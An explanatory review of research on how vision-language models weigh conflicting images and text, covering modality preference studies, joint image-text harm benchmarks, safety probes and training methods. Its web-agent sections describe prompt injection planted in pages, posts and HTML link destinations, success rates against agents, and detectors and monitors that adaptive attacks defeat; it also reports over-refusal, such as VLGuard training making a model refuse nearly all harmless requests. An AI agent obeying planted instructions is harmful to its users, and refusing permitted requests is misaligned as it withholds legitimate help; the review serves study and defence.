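Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, gave ten models questions about pictures and added a short text that was true, false or irrelevant. They recorded each model's answer from the picture alone, from the text alone and from both together. Keeping only the questions where the first two answers differed, they sorted the combined answers into three groups: those that matched the image answer, those that matched the text answer and those that matched neither. If the shares of the first two groups are $p_{\text{img}}$ and $p_{\text{txt}}$, then

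$$\text{text preference} = \frac{p_{\text{txt}}}{p_{\text{txt}} + p_{\text{img}}}$$

The table shows results with false text for five of the models, in percent. The accuracy figures are for questions about photographs.

| Model | Accuracy, picture only | Accuracy, false text added | Text preference, photographs | Text preference, documents | Text preference, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
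| Claude Sonnet | 66.9 | 68.2 | 9.6 | 3.2 | 29.1 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4 | 70.8 | 27.1 | 18.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5 | 50.8 | 29.2 | 37.4 | 70.2 |
| Claude Haiku | 50.1 | 25.5 | 82.7 | 47.7 | 77.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5 | 28.7 | 85.5 | 87.8 | 84.2 |

Text preference leaves out answers that match neither source, so it can understate how often a model departs from the image answer. If a model gives the image answer to 60 of 100 questions, the text answer to 25 and some other answer to 15, its text preference is 25/85, or 29%, but it has failed to give the image answer 40 times. Something similar probably happened with Qwen2-VL-7B, whose accuracy on photographs fell by 35 points although its text preference was only 29.2%.

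Deng and colleagues call the pattern "blind faith in text". The description fits LLaVA-NeXT-7B well, because its text preference was about the same for true text (86.3%) as for false text (85.5%). Claude Sonnet is an exception, since its accuracy on photographs did not fall. In every test, a sentence before the text warned the models that the text might contain errors.

Models tended to follow the text when they were confident in their text-only answer and unsure of their image-only answer, and to follow the image in the opposite case. When they were unsure of both, they often gave a third answer. This effect of confidence may explain why most models favoured the text more strongly on mathematics, where images are harder to interpret.

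Other factors had smaller or less certain effects. Models' answers followed the text more often when it seemed relevant to the question than when it was plainly irrelevant. In the LLaVA-NeXT family, increasing the language model from 7 to 34 billion parameters lowered text preference from 85.5% to 67.6% when the text was false. Placing the text before the image raised text preference in Phi-3.5, the only model in that test. Telling Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the image instead of the text lowered its average text preference only from 16.8% to 14.2%.

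Deng and colleagues suggest that models favor text because they are trained on much more text than image-text data. To support this, they prove that such an imbalance loosens the bound on a model's error with mixed inputs. But this bound doesn't determine which source a model will follow when it makes a mistake, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

### The pull towards images

All of Deng's questions were about the picture, so a model that always favoured images would have looked accurate. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) paired photographs with false captions, such as a dog with "A photo of a cat", and asked four models of about 7 billion parameters each either what the image showed or what the caption said.

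Two of the models, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision, lost far more accuracy when asked about the caption than about the image. They often named the object in the photograph instead, even though the prompt contained the caption. Qwen2.5-VL-7B showed the opposite pattern on CIFAR-10, a set of images 32 pixels wide, where it reported the caption correctly 98.3% of the time but the image only 34.5%. On the larger photographs of Pascal VOC, it reported the caption correctly 86.0% of the time and the image 91.7%.

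Hua and colleagues used linear probes on the models' internal states to test whether these errors occurred because the models lost one of the two labels or failed to detect the conflict. On Pascal VOC, the probes recovered both the image label and the caption label with high accuracy in all but the early layers, whichever one the question was about. Another probe, trained to distinguish matching pairs from contradictory ones, approached 100% accuracy in the final layers. So the information needed to detect the conflict was available, but the models did not reliably use it.

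The researchers then clustered the internal states and checked whether the clusters followed the image labels or the caption labels. When Qwen2.5-VL answered badly on CIFAR-100, a related set of tiny images, its states clustered by caption even when the question was about the image. Across models, datasets and question types, accuracy correlated strongly (0.94) with how well the states clustered by the requested modality. This correlation is less informative than it looks because it was measured at the last layer, where the states probably already reflect the answer the model is about to give.

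Interventions give better evidence about causes. Each layer contains attention heads, units that determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. Hua and colleagues found heads in Qwen2.5-VL that promoted the image answer, heads that promoted the caption answer, and "router" heads that promoted whichever one was requested in the question. They multiplied the heads' outputs by ten, one head at a time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

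| Head amplified | Asked about image, Pascal VOC | Asked about image, CIFAR-10 | Asked about caption, Pascal VOC | Asked about caption, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7 | 34.5 | 86.0 | 98.3 |
| Router | 95.2 | 44.5 | 92.3 | 98.1 |
| Image | 96.3 | 47.5 | 55.0 | 90.5 |
| Caption | 73.5 | 24.8 | 96.3 | 99.3 |

The image and caption heads mostly reduce one kind of error while increasing another. The router head helps with both kinds of question on Pascal VOC, which suggests the model has some mechanism for following the request. But Qwen2.5-VL still gave the wrong answer for more than half of the CIFAR-10 images.

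### Why the preference changes

The two studies are compatible because vision-language models have no fixed preference for image or text. Hua also found a preference for text in some models and datasets, and Deng found some models that mostly followed the image. The studies also used different kinds of text. Deng's texts were written to answer the question, while Hua's captions were only labels.

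The same model can follow either the image or the text, depending on how clear the image is. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Modality Preference*, gave Qwen3-VL-8B images with contradictory text, then blurred the images in three steps. With the image alone, the model's accuracy fell gradually from 85.4% to 65.1%. With contradictory text present, the share of answers that followed the image fell from 47.3% to 3.2%. At the strongest blur, the model could still answer about two-thirds of the questions from the image alone, but it almost never followed the image when the text gave a different answer.

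Pan's team also found large differences between benchmarks. Qwen3-VL-8B followed the image in 93.1% of cases on one benchmark and 20.1% on another. Its predecessor, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, followed the image in only 6.9% of cases on the first benchmark. Asking the models to reason step by step on that benchmark lowered Qwen3-VL's rate to 37.9% and raised Qwen2.5-VL's to 79.1%. A developer who measures modality preference on one benchmark with one way of prompting could easily draw the wrong conclusion about another task or the next version of a model.

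The order of the inputs can matter just as much. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* tested 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with two contradictory passages, one typed and the other shown as a picture of text. Both passages also contradicted the model's earlier answer from memory. Preference scores ranged from −100 for models that followed only the typed passage to +100 for those that followed only the picture. The table shows some results on ConflictQA, a dataset in which the two passages were written separately.

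| Model | Picture first | Typed passage first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +79 | +85 |
| GPT-5.4 | +2 | +63 |
| InternVL3-8B | −93 | +59 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | −82 | −86 |

InternVL3-8B mostly followed whichever passage came last. In all, eight of the 13 models switched between favoring the picture and favoring the text when the order changed on ConflictQA, and six did so on a dataset of passages that differed only in a name. On that second dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.5's strong preference for pictures shrank to +4 and +19. The order effect usually ran in the opposite direction from the one Deng's team found in Phi-3.5, where text had more influence if it came first.

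The scores can exaggerate how often a model favors one passage over the other, because they ignore answers that follow neither. A model that followed the picture on 9% of questions and the typed passage on 1% would score +80. Even so, the switches in sign are hard to reconcile with a stable rule for weighing evidence. None of these studies covers the most capable models of late 2026, so it is unclear how much of the instability remains in them.

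### Telling a model which source to follow

If the user or developer knows which source is reliable, the model only has to report that source faithfully. Explicit instructions help newer models do this somewhat. When Pan and colleagues told Qwen3-VL-8B to answer from the image, the share of answers that followed the image on the MC² benchmark rose from 47.3% to 61.1%. Telling it to answer from the text raised the share that followed the text from 42.2% to 64.6%.

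Pan's team had much more success by intervening on attention heads. Using ten examples, they identified the 30 heads that most influenced which modality the model followed, then shifted their attention towards the chosen modality. The model gave the image answer 79.5% of the time when they shifted attention towards the image, and the text answer 86.8% of the time when they shifted it towards the text. Shifting 30 random heads had almost no effect, and shifting all of the more than 1,000 heads worked no better than shifting the selected 30.

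Steering adds a number to the attention scores of tokens from the trusted modality and subtracts it from those of the other. At the chosen strength of 30, this multiplies the relative weight of the trusted tokens by about $e^{60}$ in the most influential head, so effectively none of that head's attention goes to the other modality. Deleting the unwanted input did slightly better, with 85.4% correct from the image alone and 87.9% from the text alone.

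Keeping both inputs helps when they agree, since an image with matching text raised accuracy to 94.5%. Pan's team therefore added a version that first runs the model on the image and the text separately, compares the two predictions, and shifts attention strongly only if they differ. This comparison acts as an external conflict detector but requires extra computation. Someone must still specify the trusted source in advance, and the method doesn't address cases where each source is right about part of the answer. Reinforcement learning on conflicting inputs is one attempt to teach models to judge what to trust from each source.

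### Web agents and the two versions of a page

Conflicts between image and text become a security problem when a model acts on what it receives. A web agent, for example, is a model that operates websites for a user by clicking and typing. It may receive each page as a screenshot, as text, or as both. The text may be HTML, the code that tells the browser what to display and where each link leads, or an accessibility tree, an outline of the page's buttons, links and other elements.

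A phishing site can put a misleading brand name in its HTML to evade detection, so the HTML may contradict the screenshot. Deng's team tested how models handle this by asking them to identify a website's brand from both. With misleading HTML, the accuracy of the open model Molmo-7B-D fell from 87.4% to 41.4%. The screenshot contained the evidence needed to reject the false text, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet lost no accuracy.

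A screenshot can also leave out information needed to spot an attack. It usually shows a button's label but not where the button leads. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, built 360 test pages that exploit this. The visible part of each attack looked ordinary, and the harmful destination appeared only in the HTML, so a checker that received only the screenshot could not know that clicking was dangerous.

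Agents that received a screenshot and a list of the page's clickable elements faced the opposite mismatch, because the words of the attack appeared only in the screenshot. Neither a classifier that examined the page's text nor two detectors that examined the image flagged any attacks. The element list did not protect the agents either, because it gave each button's label and role but not its destination. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 89.3% of the time against these agents and 92.0% of the time against agents that received only screenshots.

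### Does a second channel protect?

*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) studied attacks in which an outsider plants instructions in a forum post, chat message or shared file that an agent will read. It compared agents that received only screenshots with agents that also received the accessibility tree. The table shows the attack success rate and the percentage of the users' own tasks that the agents completed.

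| Agent | Attack success, screenshot | Attack success, tree added | User tasks, screenshot | User tasks, tree added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.2 | 54.2 | 80.0 | 76.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 39.3 | 33.5 | 98.2 | 95.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 42.9 | 38.7 | 96.2 | 84.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer-use version | 31.2 | 16.4 | 77.2 | 66.7 |
| Operator (OpenAI) | 7.6 | 8.5 | 76.8 | 60.6 |

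Attack success fell for every agent except Operator, which had built-in checks that could stop an attack by asking the user. The agents also completed fewer of the users' tasks, so part of the fall may be because they got less done overall. However, they also started on the attacker's goal less often. For the computer-use version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, such attempts fell from 74.4% to 58.7% of cases, so the tree probably helped the agents recognise or ignore some planted instructions.

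Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, did the opposite, adding screenshots for an agent that already had the tree. Attacks succeeded in 9 of 104 runs (8.7%) with the tree alone and in 11 of 105 (10.5%) with both, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

That result does not contradict RedTeamCUA, because adding a text version to a picture may help even if adding a picture to the text does not. The TRAP comparison is also too small to rule out an important effect. A rough 95% confidence interval for the change in attack success runs from a fall of about 6 percentage points to a rise of about 10, so screenshots could have cut the success rate by more than half or doubled it. The test used one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on a copy of one calendar website, where the model completed only about a tenth of its ordinary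 tasks.

In both experiments, the planted text could reach the agent through either channel, so the second channel mostly repeated the first. Neither experiment tests whether an agent would notice a fact that appears in only one channel.

Adding a channel may not make detection easier for an outside monitor either. Liao and colleagues tested the PromptArmor detector on 50 of their most successful attacks. Running on GPT-4o, it caught 30% from screenshots and 8% from accessibility trees. Running on GPT-4.1, it caught 2% from screenshots and 28% from accessibility trees. Even if the better model for each channel had caught different attacks, the two together would have missed 42%.

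Newer agents were better at noticing attacks on their own. In runs where the agents had to navigate to the planted text themselves, Claude Opus 4.5 explicitly identified the attack in 3 cases and carried it out in 38 of 46. Claude Opus 4.6 identified it in 25 of 50 cases and carried it out in the other 25. Recognising the attack was evidently enough for Opus 4.6 to resist it.

### Which defences held

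Zhang, Zhong and their colleagues tested defences first against fixed attacks and then against adaptive ones, in which the attacker knows how the defence works and can revise the page after a failure. The table shows how often, in percent, the agent completed the attacker's goal. "With list" means the agent received the list of clickable elements as well as the screenshot.

| Defence | Fixed, with list | Fixed, screenshot only | Adaptive, with list | Adaptive, screenshot only |
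|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3 | 92.0 | – | – |
| SnapGuard | 15.9 | 24.3 | 80.6 | 78.3 |
| DeAction | 70.4 | 60.9 | 74.1 | 88.3 |
| In-Context Defense | 90.9 | 36.9 | 95.2 | 69.8 |
| WARD-2B | 87.0 | 91.5 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| Warnings in the agent's instructions (three versions) | 89.4–93.7 | 96.5–98.7 | 94.8–97.4 | 98.7–99.3 |

SnapGuard, which examines only screenshots, looked by far the best against fixed attacks. Nearly all its alarms came from a measure of the page's visual complexity, and many pages triggered alarms because their screenshots had plain borders. SnapGuard did not identify the button as dangerous, and most of its protection disappeared once attackers adapted the page.

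DeAction checks whether each action fits the user's task, so it can flag a click without knowing where it leads. It was the most effective defence for agents with the element list, but the adaptive attack still succeeded 74.1% of the time. It also raised alarms in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages. In-Context Defense, which gives the agent examples of cautious behaviour, was the most effective for agents with only screenshots, though 69.8% of adaptive attacks still succeeded. The examples had no such benefit for agents with the element list.

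Zhang and colleagues also retrained the WARD-2B detector on their own attack pages. The fixed attacks' success rate fell to zero, but false alarms on similar pages with harmless notices rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for screenshot-only agents and to 76.7% for agents given the list. The detector had apparently learned to flag this kind of notice rather than dangerous destinations. The zero success rate was also measured on fixed attacks of the kind used in training, so it doesn't show that the detector would withstand an attacker who adapts.

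These rates come from agents built on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model, and may not carry over to the strongest agents. But pages that had succeeded against Qwen3-VL-8B also worked on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, 84.1% of the time with the element list and 92.2% with screenshots alone. The attacks worked without altering individual pixels, a separate technique that the benchmark excludes.

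## Harm that appears only when image and text are read together

A photograph and a question can be consistent with each other and still be dangerous together. In the spoiled-food example from Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, neither the photograph nor the question about serving the dish is harmful alone. A model that detects every contradiction between image and text could still explain how to plate the spoiled chicken, because the question does not contradict the photograph.

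This kind of harm, called joint harm, also differs from cross-modal safety drift, in which refusals that a model learned on text weaken when an image is present. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) examines this drift.

### Why checking the pieces separately fails

Suppose a filter gives each input a harm score h between 0 and 1 and refuses anything that reaches a threshold κ. Joint harm occurs when

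$$\max\{h(\text{image}),\, h(\text{text})\} < \kappa \le h(\text{image and text together})$$

A filter that checks the image and text separately against a harm threshold of 0.5 would pass both the photograph of spoiled food and the question about serving it if they scored 0.3 and 0.1, even if the two together scored 0.8. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would stop the dangerous request, but it would also block a harmless request to describe the spoiled dish. No threshold on the separate scores can fix this, because the same photograph and question also occur in harmless combinations.

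The condition applies equally to inputs with more than two pieces. In tests by Rashid and colleagues, for example, divided images got past refusals learned on whole images.

### Benchmarks for joint harm

*Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) introduced SIUO, a benchmark in which the image and the text are each harmless but their combination is not. Its cases cover nine areas, including self-harm, crime and privacy. People wrote 167 of them, and 102 were written with the help of GPT-4o. Such cases are hard to produce automatically. GPT-4o wrote 1,019 questions for 2,000 images, but only 102 passed a text-only safety check and human review. The safety filters of two commercial services rated about 95% and 96% of the finished inputs as safe. In the original tests, GPT-4V had the highest share of safe answers, at 53.3%, and 13 of the 15 models scored below 50%.

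In *Safe Semantics, Unsafe Interpretations*, Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a similar five-stage procedure to build the SSUI dataset. GPT-4o describes a possible danger in a photograph, writes a question, explains the danger step by step and revises the question so that it doesn't repeat what the image shows. A separate check removes questions that are unsafe as text alone, and people review the rest. One example pairs a picture of railway tracks with a request to encourage taking photos. GPT-4o answered 58.9% of the cases safely, and 80.9% when its prompt included worked examples from SSUI. Gemini 1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL each improved by about 20 percentage points. Since every SSUI case contains a hidden danger, the examples may partly have made the models more likely to assume there is one.

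Neither SIUO nor SSUI includes harmless counterparts to its harmful examples, so a model that added a warning to every answer would get a perfect safety score. Both teams therefore also measured whether the answers were useful.

MSSBench, introduced in *Multimodal Situational Safety* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024), pairs each request with a safe scene and an unsafe one. For example, a question about how to practise running appears with a photograph of either a clear path or a cliff edge. The benchmark has 1,200 image-text pairs for chat assistants and 760 for household robots. Claude 3.5 Sonnet responded appropriately to 94.8% of the safe chat scenes but only 43.5% of the unsafe ones. For GPT-4o, the figures were 98.8% and 19.8%. On unsafe robot tasks, Claude scored 13.4% and GPT-4o scored 3.9%. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) reports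 that models did better when they also received a correct caption, so some of the difficulty was in interpreting the scene.

*VLSBench* (2024) reports that in earlier safety tests, the typed question often revealed the danger in the image. This explained the odd result that safety training on text alone had worked about as well as training on images and text. VLSBench contains about 2,200 image-text pairs without this leak, where training on both modalities worked better.

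HoliSafe labels the image, the text and their combination separately. *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026) describes HoliSafe's five groups of cases: everything safe, only the combination unsafe, unsafe text with a safe image, unsafe image with safe text, and everything unsafe. Because only one of the five covers harm that arises solely from the combination, a model can score high on average and still score low on that group.

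### Current scores and a rule that ignores the picture

*What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) reports the most recent MSSBench scores. The table shows the percentage of chat cases each model classified correctly. The last column covers a smaller, corrected set of 88 pairs.

| Model | Safe scenes | Unsafe scenes | All | Corrected set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.3 | 82.5 | 88.4 | 92.0 |
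| Muse Spark 1.3 | 84.3 | 79.3 | 81.8 | 81.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.5 | 75.8 | 79.2 | 79.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5 | 61.2 | 78.8 | 83.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 92.5 | 64.2 | 78.3 | 84.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 84.8 | 63.5 | 74.2 | 71.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 81.8 | 49.7 | 65.8 | 66.5 |
| "Unsafe if the longest side exceeds 640 pixels" | 93.0 | 71.7 | 82.3 | 50.0 |

These scores look far better than those from 2024, but the two sets aren't comparable. The 2026 models apparently only had to label each case as safe or unsafe, while the 2024 models wrote full answers, which GPT-4o judged. *Think in Safety* (2025) notes that MSSBench's scoring of full answers can count a helpful answer to a safe request as wrong because it also mentions a risk.

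The last row shows the results of a rule that uses only image size, and only Claude Opus 5.5 clearly beats it. The rule works because the safe photographs came from COCO, a standard research collection, while the unsafe ones came from a web search and tended to be larger. In the corrected set, paired images match in size, so the rule does no better than guessing.

A model could thus score well on MSSBench without understanding the scenes, but the tested models did not necessarily do so. When Barrios and Barrios padded every image to the same size, results hardly changed for the two small open models that had ranked the scenes best. Most of the commercial models also scored about as well as before or better on the corrected set.

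### Five benchmarks, each solvable from one modality

Zhang and colleagues looked for such shortcuts in five public benchmarks: MSSBench, VLGuard, MMSafeAware, part of MOSSBench, and VSCBench. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) designed *VSCBench* to catch both missed dangers and needless refusals, using 3,600 image-text pairs that have similar images or wording but differ in safety.

The audit's main measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe case gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two unsafe cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and two safe ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The unsafe case scores higher in three of the four unsafe-safe pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

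In three of the benchmarks, a simple classifier that used only coarse colour statistics separated safe cases from unsafe ones, with an AUROC of 0.895 on the MOSSBench subset, 0.989 on VLGuard and 1.000 on MMSafeAware. On VSCBench and MSSBench it did little better than chance, at 0.593 and 0.586. However, probes on the visual tokens reached 0.876 to 0.899 on photographs they had not seen in training. Because the image came before the question, those tokens could contain no information about what the user had asked. Giving the probes access to the question raised their AUROC by at most 0.017 and often lowered it.

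A model can legitimately rely on the image. In MSSBench, the two scenes in a pair come with the same request, so only the image can distinguish them. However, each of the 578 photographs Zhang and colleagues examined appears with several requests and has the same label every time. This is a weakness because a model can learn that cliff edges are unsafe without considering whether the user wants to run there or have the view described.

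To remove this shortcut, the researchers took 198 photographs from MOSSBench and paired each with a harmless prompt and a harmful one. The label could then no longer be predicted from the image alone, but it could be predicted from the wording. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe given the text with a blank grey picture reached an AUROC of 0.9645, compared with 0.9390 for a probe given the text with the real photograph. Deleting obviously dangerous words would not have solved the problem, since the text-only probe still reached 0.976 on the 133 pairs that contained none of 80 listed hazard words. This is apparently because harmless and harmful prompts differ in phrasing.

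According to Barrios and Barrios, HoliSafe has the same problem because the two cases in a pair share one image. Without that image, the best of 14 open models reached an AUROC of 0.914, and seven ranked the cases better than they did with it.

### A test that needs both modalities

Zhang and colleagues then built a test in which no rule based on one modality can do well. They took safe and unsafe scenes from MSSBench and combined each with a request to act and a request to describe. Applied to the food example, each group looks like this:

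| Photograph | "Describe the dish" | "How should I serve it?" |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh food | safe | safe |
| Spoiled food | safe | unsafe |

The test has 600 such groups, and a probe succeeds on a group if it gives the highest risk score to the one unsafe combination. A rule that uses only the text must give "how should I serve it?" the same score for fresh and spoiled food. Even if it scores serving above describing, the unsafe case ties for first place with a safe one, and breaking the tie at random gives the right answer half the time. A rule that uses only the image must likewise give both requests about spoiled food the same score, so neither rule can exceed 50%.

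The limit is higher if all the cases go into one pool and AUROC is the measure. Take a text-only rule that always ranks serving above describing. An unsafe case beats both kinds of safe case that ask for a description. Against the remaining kind, the same sort of serving request with a safe photograph, it does no better than even, because every such request appears equally often with safe and unsafe scenes. The three kinds of safe case are equally common, so the ceiling is

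$$\frac{1 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}}{3} = \frac{5}{6} \approx 0.833$$

The same calculation applies to image-only rules, with the roles of photographs and requests swapped. A monitor could reach an AUROC of 0.83 here without access to the photograph, a score that would look respectable in most papers.

Single-modality probes scored at or below 50% on the groups, as the derivation requires. Probes on the state of the last prompt token, which can draw on both the image and the text, ranked the unsafe case first in 95.8% of groups for Qwen3-VL-8B and 93.0% for SmolVLM2-2.2B. These scores come from a layer about a third of the way through each model.

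Nearly all of Qwen3-VL-8B's errors concerned the scene. When the photograph stayed the same, the probe always ranked the request to act above the request to describe. This distinction was probably easy, because the descriptions came from only eight templates and the researchers didn't test the probes on new wordings.

### Why readable information is no proof of fusion

The joint probes show that the model's internal state contains both pieces of information, but not that the model has combined them. Zhang and colleagues checked this by running each model on the image without the request and on the request without the image, then training a probe on the two concatenated vectors. Although the image and the text had never interacted inside the model, the probe ranked the unsafe case first in 93.0% of groups for Qwen3-VL-8B and 85.9% for SmolVLM2-2.2B.

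A probe can pass this test by adding separate scores for the image and the text. If it gives one point for spoiled food in the photograph and one for a request to serve the food, the unsafe combination scores 2, two of the safe ones score 1, and the last scores 0. The unsafe combination ranks highest even though the photograph never affects how the probe scores the request.

Probes on a joint state did somewhat better than probes on the separately encoded states, by 2.8 percentage points in Qwen3-VL-8B and 7.1 in SmolVLM2-2.2B. The reported accuracies are consistent with a test set of 71 groups, which would make these differences two groups and five groups. By the last layer, just before the model starts its answer, the joint probes had fallen to 83.1% and 55.6%, below the probes on the separately encoded states. The combined information was therefore harder to extract, at least with a linear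 probe, at the point where it mattered most for the answer.

A stricter test would use cases that addition cannot solve. Suppose one photograph shows a painkiller for people and another shows one for dogs, and the user asks for a dose either for herself or for her dog. The two mismatched combinations are dangerous and the two matched ones are ordinary. With a score a for the photograph and b for the request, any additive rule gives

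$$\big[a_{\text{people}} + b_{\text{dog}}\big] + \big[a_{\text{dogs}} + b_{\text{herself}}\big] = \big[a_{\text{people}} + b_{\text{herself}}\big] + \big[a_{\text{dogs}} + b_{\text{dog}}\big]$$

The two dangerous cases on the left always have the same total as the two safe cases on the right, so the rule can't rank both dangerous cases above both safe ones. Winoground has the same structure, with two images, two captions and two correct pairings. To pass such a safety test, a probe would have to use information about how the photograph and the request relate.

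### Why the probes transferred poorly

A probe on a model's internal states is attractive as a safety monitor because it adds almost no delay. In Qwen3-VL-8B it took 0.234 milliseconds per request, compared with 96 milliseconds for running the model a second time with a safety prompt. But Zhang and colleagues found that a probe trained on MSSBench was nearly useless on VSCBench, and vice versa, with AUROC falling to between 0.53 and 0.67 in Qwen3-VL-8B and between 0.48 and 0.56 in SmolVLM2-2.2B.

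Part of the failure came from thresholds. A threshold that should have wrongly flagged 5% of safe cases flagged up to 79.5% of them in the new benchmark. Developers can correct this if they have enough known safe examples from the new setting.

The larger problem was that the transferred probes' scores did not separate unsafe cases from safe ones well, which no change of threshold can fix. With the threshold reset to give about 5% false alarms, these probes caught only 6% to 14% of the unsafe cases, while random scores would catch about 5%. Probes trained on the target benchmark caught 34% to 89%, but the top of that range is inflated because many MSSBench photographs appeared in both the training and the test data. On entirely new photographs, the share caught in Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 88.0% to 29.9%.

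Shortcuts explain this result well. These probes used only the visual tokens, because adding the request hadn't helped on the public benchmarks, and they learned what unsafe photographs look like in one collection. Another collection has different hazards and a different style. The result therefore doesn't show whether the joint probes from the four-way test would transfer. Those probes succeeded on one set of scenes and eight description templates, which gives little reason to assume they would.

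### From recognising a danger to warning about it

A model may also have the relevant information but not use it in its answer. Barrios and Barrios gave two small open models ordinary questions from 150 MSSBench pairs, with no instruction to consider safety. In one pair, the user wanted camera settings for photographing moving trains and was above a rail yard in one image and standing on the track in the other. Three AI judges decided whether each answer mentioned any risk.

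Qwen3.5-2B warned in 55.3% of the unsafe scenes and 45.3% of the safe ones. LFM2.5-VL-3B warned in 24.7% and 26.0%, so its warnings didn't help distinguish unsafe scenes from safe ones. For the track photograph, both models gave advice on shutter speed and neither mentioned the track. Yet when asked to classify the same cases as safe or unsafe, both gave the unsafe scene the higher risk score in at least 92% of the pairs. Because the prompts differed, the two results don't measure the same ability, but a developer who tested only classification would greatly overestimate how often the models warn users. Larger models may do better.

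Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm*, examined models' reasoning. Their benchmark, MuPHI, has 1,630 pictures with captions printed on them. Many of the pictures appear twice, once with a caption that makes the combination harmful and once with a caption that keeps it harmless. In one example, banknotes emerge from a machine above the words "look like a million bucks", and the image and caption together suggest counterfeiting. One model correctly described the machine and explained the idiom, but called the combination harmless.

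That pattern was common among the six open models in the test. They described the picture and the words adequately in at least 87.5% of cases, but explained why the combination was harmful in only 52% to 76%. When the caption changed from harmful to harmless, models gave the right verdict on both versions at most 35% of the time. *EviSafe* (Li and Liu, 2026) applies the same idea more broadly, with 1,181 scenarios and 2,452 variants that change the evidence that safety depends on.

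Some of the errors were missed harm, but the open models also flagged too many harmless combinations as harmful. GPT-5.5 was better at recognising these as harmless, which is the main reason it had the best score on MuPHI, 81.1 on a scale where guessing gives about 50. Telling models to describe the image and the text separately before judging the combination raised the open models' scores by 17.5 points on average but lowered GPT-5.5's by 3.4.

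### Training a model to judge the combination

Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGRPO*, turned this kind of step-by-step judgement into a training method. The model first describes the image, then labels the image, the text and their combination as safe or unsafe, and finally answers or refuses. For each training example it produces eight responses, which a fixed set of rules scores. Training makes the responses with above-average scores more likely. The score is

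$$R = F \times (0.5\,T + 0.5\,B)$$

where F is 1 if the response follows the required format and 0 otherwise. T, the label score, is 0 if the label for the combination is wrong. If that label is right, T is 0.5, plus 0.25 for a correct image label and 0.25 for a correct text label. B is 1 only if the combination label is right and the model also acts correctly, by refusing an unsafe request or answering a safe one.

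Suppose the model gets the question about serving spoiled food. If it labels the combination unsafe and refuses, but mislabels the text, T is 0.75, B is 1 and R is 0.875. If it labels the combination safe, it scores 0, even if it labels the image and text correctly or refuses. The rules therefore favour judging the combination, which separate checks of the image and text leave out.

The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. The SIUO score is the average safety rating from an AI judge, rescaled to 100, so it isn't comparable with the 53.3% for GPT-4V. MOSSBench measures how often a model refuses harmless requests paired with images that may seem alarming.

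| Method | SIUO safety score | Harmless requests refused (%) | Average on five general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5 | 21.0 | 78.0 |
| VLGuard (training on safety examples) | 90.5 | 95.0 | 16.9 |
| ECSO (converting images to text at run time) | 89.3 | 26.3 | 78.0 |
| Think in Safety (training on written safety reasoning) | 88.8 | 64.0 | 52.0 |
| SafeGRPO | 94.3 | 20.0 | 78.8 |

A safety score can mislead unless the model is also tested on harmless requests, as VLGuard's result shows. Training on its examples improved the SIUO score by four points but made the model refuse nearly every harmless request on MOSSBench. The model's scores on the general tests also collapsed, but this was partly because it stopped putting answers in the expected format. SafeGRPO improved safety about twice as much without increasing needless refusals. It reduced them by one point, but that is only about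 three requests out of 300, and the model still refused one harmless request in five.

Some doubts remain about what SafeGRPO taught the model. SIUO has no safe versions of its cases, and MOSSBench uses different images and requests from SIUO's, so neither tests whether the model changes its answer when only the scene changes. Part of the training data came from VLGuard, where colour statistics alone nearly separate safe cases from unsafe ones. GPT-5 relabelled the data, and the researchers discarded every example with a middling score, which leaves out the uncertain cases where judging image and text together is hardest. The reward also accepts only a refusal when the combination is unsafe, although a better answer about spoiled food would tell the user to throw it away.

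Models trained only on verdicts can do badly outside their training data. Saha and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to label MuPHI cases, and it scored 91.6 on MuPHI but averaged only 59.6 on three collections of real memes. They then also rewarded explanations that connected the image to the text. Scores on unfamiliar collections rose by an average of 2.5 points for models trained on three of the four datasets, but most fell for models trained on the fourth, a set of hateful memes with inconsistent labels. Gains in judging both versions of a case correctly were also modest, at most 5.4 points.

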